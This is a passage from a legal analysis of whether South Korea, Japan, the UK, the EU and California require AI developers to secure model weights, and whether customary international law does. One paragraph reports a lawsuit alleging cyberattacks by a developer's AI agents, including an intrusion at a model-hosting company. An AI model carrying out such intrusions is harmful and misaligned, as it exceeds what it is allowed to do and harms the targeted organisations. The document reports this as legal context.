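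The patient's family might sue the developer in any of the three countries. Japanese and Korean law both allow claims for harm caused by negligence. English courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected claims against the owner of an empty cinema after vandals started a fire there that damaged neighbouring buildings. But one of the judges, Lord Goff, accepted that an owner could be liable for negligently creating a source of danger that others might foreseeably set off.

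That exception might apply to a model with strong hacking capabilities. The family would still have to prove that the attackers used this model and that they could not have done the same damage with another one. The second point would be hard to prove if the attackers could have legally downloaded a similar model.

### The answers side by side

The table covers what public authorities could require of the developer and leaves out private lawsuits. "Settled" means a binding rule clearly applies to these facts, "arguable" means one applies only under a disputed interpretation, and "none" means no binding rule applies. The penalty listed is the maximum the developer could face.

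| | August: poor security | September: weights copied | December: fatal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Arguable. AI Basic Act, Article 32; science ministry; 30 million won, only for disobeying an order | Settled. Network Act, report within 24 hours; science ministry or Korea Internet and Security Agency; 30 million won (2025) | Arguable. AI Basic Act, Article 32, and draft notice, Article 8; science ministry; 30 million won, only for disobeying an order |
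| Japan | None. Advice only | None | Arguable. AI Promotion Act, Articles 7 and 16, cooperation with an inquiry; national government; no penalty |
| United Kingdom | None. Advice only | None | None |
| European Union | Settled. AI Act, Article 55(1)(d); European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Arguable. Article 55(1)(c), incident report; same authority and maximum | Settled. Article 55(1)(c), incident report; same authority and maximum |
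| California | Settled if the server breaks the developer's published framework. SB 53; Attorney General; $1 million per violation | None, because nobody has been hurt | Settled. SB 53, report within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General can seek $1 million |

The last two rows assume that the developer offers the model in the EU and California and exceeds California's revenue threshold. The model passed the EU's computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP well before the later training. California's law also counts later training, so the model passed California's computing threshold at the same point as South Korea's.

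Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU definition that BSA quotes includes an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, so it fits the hospital attack better than South Korea's draft does. It doesn't clearly cover a theft that has hurt nobody. The EU's voluntary code partly covers such thefts, because it asks signatories to submit an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

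### Which change of fact matters most?

The answers would change most if the model contained personal data. Suppose it had memorised patients' names and diagnoses and would repeat them if prompted in the right way. The UK's answer for August would change from "none" to "arguable", with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September the developer might have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours. South Korea's privacy regulator, whose maximum fine in 2025 was 3% of turnover, could also become involved. The argument would be harder to make in Japan, where the regulator usually does not treat learned parameters as personal information.

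Other changes to the facts would matter mainly in South Korea. If the trade and industry minister had designated the weights as a national core technology, the developer would clearly have had to protect them in August and report the leak in September. That duty is firmer than the one based on the privacy argument, but before the 2025 amendments the fine for refusing the protective measures was at most 10 million won. If an employee had copied the weights with a valid password, the Network Act would probably not require a report, and the first three rows would have no settled answer. Without the later training, the model would fall below the thresholds in both South Korea and California. Article 32 would not apply in August or December, and SB 53 would not cover the model, so California's answers for those months would become "none".

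Privacy law would have an even clearer effect if the developer kept customers' names and addresses on the same server. The developer would have to protect those records in all three countries, whether or not the weights are personal data. It would also have to report the break-in to the privacy regulator. The deadline is 72 hours in South Korea, normally 72 hours in the UK, and about three to five days for a first report in Japan. Protecting that server better would also make the weights harder to steal, but the developer could instead comply by moving the customer records to a more secure server and leaving the weights where they were.

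## What the three frameworks show about converging state practice

South Korea, Japan and the UK would respond differently to the same theft, although all three governments have supported international texts that mention model weights. Someone who says that states are converging on weight security could mean any of three things:

- governments agree that developers should protect their weights
- states are adopting similar laws that require developers to do so
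- customary international law already obliges states to make their developers do so

It takes different evidence to show that a government thinks developers should protect their weights, that it makes this a legal duty, and that it believes international law requires it to do so. The UK thinks developers should protect their weights but leaves the matter to them. A state can also pass a law for its own reasons without believing that international law requires it.

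### Do governments agree that weights need protection?

Officials have come close to saying that state practice is converging. The US Secretary of Homeland Security called the cyber agencies' 2023 guidelines a "historic agreement", and governments also supported the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. This is good evidence that a group of mostly wealthy governments shares the aim of securing model weights.

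However, agencies from only 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. That is about 9% of the United Nations' 193 members, and China was not among them. The texts also do not specify a level of protection, so these governments may disagree about which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

The agreement also concerns only weights that a developer wants to keep secret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Chinese companies have taken the lead in publishing their models' weights. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, one of these companies, announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights anyone would be able to download.

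The AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking skills on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times. Governments that fear criminals using stolen weights have much the same reason to fear published ones, but the pledges do not ask developers to keep every capable model secret. These governments agree that a developer that keeps its weights secret should guard them properly.

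### Are states adopting similar laws?

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention on AI, a treaty with a wide scope and more specific obligations on "issues on which states already converge". Someone could argue that national laws are converging on weight security in particular, but that argument would go beyond the paper, which discusses AI governance in general.

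Testing whether state practice is converging requires a count, so the table below covers duties that apply to a frontier developer's weights in general. It excludes laws that protect only some copies, such as those on a cloud service, and laws that apply only if the weights contain personal data.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to secure weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Express | AI Act, Article 55 |
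| California | Express | SB 53, through the developer's own published framework |
| South Korea | By interpretation | AI Basic Act, Article 32 |
| China | By interpretation, at most | Data Security Law |
| Japan | None | Guidelines and advice |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary code and agreements |
| United States (federal) | None | Voluntary accord |

#### How to count the EU

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 55 as placing "explicit obligations" on providers to protect their models from theft, which supports putting the EU in the first group. The EU can defensibly be counted as one jurisdiction or as 27 states, but adding France and Germany as further examples would count them twice.

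For a comparison of laws, the EU is better counted as one jurisdiction, because its institutions wrote a single text and the Commission supervises the developers that text covers. Counting the 27 member states better shows how much of the world the rule covers, but they make up only 14% of the UN's members and are all in one region.

#### How to count the US states

California's law matters more in practice than a typical state law because California regulates many of the most important developers. New York could join it when its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law is a decision by the United States as a whole.

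California is also testing its powers in court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's AI agents, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case concerns what the models did, so a judgment might do little to clarify how well a developer must guard its weights.

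The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor might well examine weight security, but a company would not break any law by ignoring the accord.

The US government is willing to use binding powers over frontier models for purposes other than securing weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. The order controlled who could use the models but did not set a standard for protecting their weights.

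#### China and everybody else

China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations that process data to take the measures needed to keep it secure, and defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. An official could argue that this definition covers weight files. At best, a duty to secure weights depends on that interpretation, and a confident answer would need closer study of Chinese rules and how the authorities apply them.

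Of the 32 states counted, 27 have an express duty, two may have one depending on how their rules are interpreted, and three have none at the national level. The count excludes the other 161 UN members. The sample probably makes weight security laws look more common than they are, since it includes several of the governments most active on AI.

#### Is there a trend?

It is hard to see a common direction in recent state practice. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, expressly requires protection of the most capable models. South Korea passed a law that December without such a requirement, and Japan followed in May 2025 with a law that requires much less. California adopted an express requirement in September 2025. In 2026 the US government settled for a voluntary accord, and the UK's programme of new laws did not include a frontier AI bill.

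South Korea and California use the same computing threshold, and both expect developers to document how they manage severe risks, so their laws are arguably converging in those two respects. However, only California's law names model weights, and even the two express duties set different standards.

Negotiators working on a proposal like that of Villalobos and Maas might wrongly assume that states already have similar laws on weight security. They could then put a detailed obligation into a treaty, only to find that Japan, the UK and the United States have no equivalent in domestic law.

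### Does customary international law already require it?

The closest published argument is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, where Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely first on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. It holds that states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty where harm could be irreversible. They then argue that the right to life in human rights law obliges states to act against the threat of extinction and to regulate private developers.

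Druzin and colleagues' argument does not rely on custom. An argument from custom needs a body of existing practice, but theirs starts from the observation that existing rules cover narrower risks and do not address extinction.

A lawyer could try to extend their reasoning to weights, since the theft of a dangerous model is irreversible too. But they accept that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still debated. A duty to reduce the risk of extinction also would not specifically require a state to secure weights rather than, for example, limit what developers may train. Anyone claiming that customary law already requires states to impose a weight security duty would therefore be making a separate argument, which has to meet the ordinary test for custom.

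#### The test for a customary rule

The usual guide is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The conclusions are not a treaty, but many governments welcomed them. A UN record of the Commission's discussions quotes the United States as calling them "an impressive draft".

A customary rule requires both state practice and *opinio juris*. State practice is what states do or deliberately refrain from doing. *Opinio juris* is a state's acceptance that the law requires or permits its conduct, not merely that the conduct is useful or polite. Practice without this acceptance is only a usage. The commentary's example is the red carpet rolled out for visiting heads of state, which every state may do but none thinks the law requires. If states hold a belief about the law but no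 practice supports it, the belief is only an aspiration.

The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission did not set a minimum number of states or a minimum period, though it rejected the idea of "instant custom". Inaction can count, but only if the state consciously refrained from acting, which cannot simply be assumed.

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) show how demanding this test is. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equidistant from the neighbouring coasts. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 treaty that contained this method, so the other two countries argued that the method had since become customary law.

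The parties cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but the court was not persuaded. More than half of the states involved had joined the treaty or soon did, and were presumably just applying it. The court found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states thought a customary rule bound them. It accepted that custom can form quickly, but only if practice in that time is "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests are specially affected.

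The court also relied on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The French steamship *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. France argued that only the country whose flag a ship flew could prosecute after a collision, and pointed out that other countries rarely did. The judges split equally, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. According to the judgment, the rarity of prosecutions showed only that states had often abstained. It would be evidence of a custom only if they had abstained because they felt obliged to.

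Supporters of a customary rule requiring developers to secure model weights cannot treat a government's silence as agreement. The lack of a British statute also doesn't prove that Britain has claimed a legal right to leave weights unprotected, but opponents don't need to prove that, because a customary rule does not exist unless the evidence establishes it.

#### Whose practice matters most?

The United Nations commentary describes specially affected states as those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For navigation, these include coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly. For foreign investment, they include both the countries that provide the money and those that receive it. The term does not refer to how powerful a state is.

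The states most involved in guarding frontier weights are those where developers train and hold them. Woodward and Rogoyski call these "producer states" and in practice mean the United States and China. These two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. South Korea, Japan, the UK, the EU and the rest of the world share the remaining 10%.

Of the three countries, the UK has the best claim to be a specially affected state, because Google DeepMind is based there. South Korean and Japanese companies also build language models, but most frontier developers are elsewhere.

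Every country is arguably specially affected, since criminals could use a stolen model against a hospital anywhere. The investment example gives this view some support, because it includes states on both sides of the activity. But if the category includes every country, it no longer gives any state's practice particular weight, and a supporter of the rule would need evidence from many more countries.

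Even if South Korea, Japan and the UK all expressly required developers to secure frontier model weights, their practice could not establish a customary rule without that of the United States and China. The United States has no such national requirement, and China has at most a disputed one. This gap weakens the case for a customary rule more than anything in the three countries' own laws.

The express duties that do exist also carry limited weight. Under the commentary, an international organisation's practice can count when its members have given it state-like powers, and the EU's power to supervise AI models probably qualifies. But how a law works in practice can matter more than its text, and the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since August 2026. California's law carries less weight than a federal law would, because the practice of central governments usually matters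 more than that of a federal state's units.

#### Did the three governments refrain on purpose?

The UK made its code on AI cyber security voluntary and did not introduce the binding rules it had promised. Ministers therefore almost certainly knew that the security of frontier model weights was a problem and that they could legislate on it.

Japan's inaction also looks deliberate, since its government led work on the Hiroshima code and then chose a law that relies on cooperation and advice.

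South Korea is harder to classify. Officials knew from the Seoul commitments that weights could be stolen, but Article 32 omits them, possibly because its drafters thought a general duty to manage risks was enough. The United Nations commentary warns against assuming that an omission is deliberate, so this omission is weak evidence for either side.

At least two of the three governments have therefore acted as if they were free to decide whether to impose a duty. According to the commentary, practice that states consider themselves legally free to follow or disregard does not contribute to a customary rule.

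#### Did anyone act out of legal obligation?

If a legislature says it is passing a law because customary law requires it, the commentary treats that statement as valuable evidence. Without such a statement, legislation usually reflects political choices. Neither the EU in Article 55 nor California in SB 53 presented its rules as carrying out a customary duty to secure weights. The EU wanted to control systemic risks in its market, and California wanted developers to be more open about catastrophic risks.

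The EU's member states are in a similar position to the treaty parties in the North Sea case. France accepts that providers must protect certain models because EU law requires it, but this does not show that France thinks customary law requires it too.

If states believed they had a duty to make developers secure their weights, one would also expect a government to protest when another country's developer lost control of a model. No government appears to have accused the United States of breaking international law when a Meta language model leaked in 2023.

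The lack of protests should carry little weight, however, because that model was far weaker than today's and few governments had a reason to object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so states have had hardly any occasion to show what they think the law requires after such a theft.

### Objections in favour of a customary duty

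#### Most silent states have no frontier developer

A country without a frontier developer has little reason to pass a law on frontier weights, so not having one doesn't show that it rejects the duty. The 161 states outside the count should therefore not be listed as opponents. The United Nations commentary likewise focuses on practice from states that had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule.

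But leaving these states out adds no support for the rule. When the International Court of Justice faced the same problem in 1969, it recognised that land-locked countries had no interest in joining a treaty about the seabed, and that other states might have stayed out for reasons besides disapproval. It still refused to treat their absence as acceptance, because "the reasons are speculative, but the facts remain". The objection also does not apply to the United States or the UK, which have frontier developers but have not imposed a national duty.

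#### Due diligence may not require a statute

In international law, due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms that arise from its territory. The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

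Applied to AI, the argument would be that a state must take reasonable steps to stop thieves from taking a dangerous model from a data centre on its territory and using it against another country, but could choose how to do so. The lack of statutes in Japan and the UK would then prove little, because inspections, contracts or help from an intelligence agency might work just as well.

This is a better argument than one that looks only for similar laws, but it has three difficulties. First, states disagree about whether the due diligence duty it depends on applies to cyber activities at all, and two of the three countries compared here are on opposite sides. In 2021 Japan said that states have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations, while the UK said that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

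*Corfu Channel* also depended on what Albania must have known. A government may not know that a developer on its territory keeps its weights on a poorly guarded server. The danger from a stolen model is also less direct than that from a minefield, because someone has to steal the weights and then use them, possibly from a third country. A supporter would have to argue that a state must find out how well its developers guard their models, not only act on what it already knows.

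A state without a statute has to show that it supervises developers in some other way. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice explained that due diligence involves both vigilance in enforcing rules and administrative control over private operators. There is little evidence of either in all three countries. The UK tests models without checking how developers store them, Japan relies on inquiries and advice, and South Korea's ministry said in January that its safety duty did not yet cover any model.

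Intelligence agencies may be secretly helping some developers secure their weights. That might be reasonable, and it might work better than a published rule. But under the United Nations conclusions, practice can contribute to custom only if other states know about it, even if the public doesn't. Secret help could therefore make weights safer without contributing to a customary rule.

#### The pledges may be the beginning of a rule

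Non-binding texts can help a customary rule to develop. The International Court of Justice has recognised that a series of resolutions may show states gradually coming to accept a rule as law, and the commentary applies similar reasoning to texts from intergovernmental conferences. Someone arguing that a customary rule is forming could cite the Hiroshima code, the cyber agencies' guidelines and the Seoul commitments, all adopted within about seven months, as the start of such a series.

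The wording of these texts makes it hard to read them as declaring an existing legal duty. The commentary starts from a text's exact words, including the terms its drafters avoided. All three texts use voluntary wording. Governments could have declared such a duty by writing that states "shall" require developers to protect their weights, but none of these texts does so.

The pledges also have not become more binding over time, since neither the later summits nor the US accord of September 2026 created an obligation. They may still lead to a binding rule, as many laws began as voluntary standards. For now, they are much better evidence that governments share an aim than that they accept a legal duty.

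### Mistakes that make convergence look stronger

#### Counting what companies do

The United Nations conclusions exclude the conduct of transnational corporations from state practice. Google DeepMind's published security levels and Anthropic's controls on its weights are therefore not signs of an international norm by themselves, even though these companies hold some of the most valuable models. Corporate conduct becomes relevant only when states endorse or react to it, for example when South Korea and the UK announced the Seoul commitments.

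Company practice also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Company conduct is not state practice, but including it would still give a mixed result.

#### Counting guidelines as law

The commentary expressly counts "the giving of administrative guidance to the private sector" as state practice. Japan's guidelines and the UK's code therefore belong in the evidence, even though they are not binding.

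When a Japanese ministry advises companies to control access to their development systems, this is an example of a state giving advice, and it is an error to describe it as a state requiring developers to do anything. If enough states gave such advice out of legal obligation, their practice would support a rule that states should advise developers.

#### Counting one text several times

The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code both reuse wording from the pledge that US companies made to the White House in July 2023, and the European standards body ETSI based two texts on the UK's code. These texts bring the same idea to new audiences, but each additional version is weak evidence that another government reached the same view independently.

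The same thing can happen with a single law. *Regulating AI Agents* describes Article 55 as an explicit duty to prevent unauthorised access, release and theft, and explains how the EU's Code of Practice puts that duty into effect. This is a reasonable description of what providers should do, but the more specific language comes from the Act's recitals and the code, not the article. Someone compiling a list of rules might count the article and the code separately, although only the article is binding.

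Together, these mistakes can make ten documents from several parts of the world look like a broad consensus on protecting AI models. The list could include the White House pledge, the Hiroshima code, the cyber agencies' guidelines, the Seoul commitments, the UK's code, its two ETSI versions, the EU's code, Article 55 and SB 53. Only Article 55 and SB 53 impose legal duties of their own. SB 53 is the law of a single US state, so Article 55 is the only one of these legal duties that applies across whole countries.
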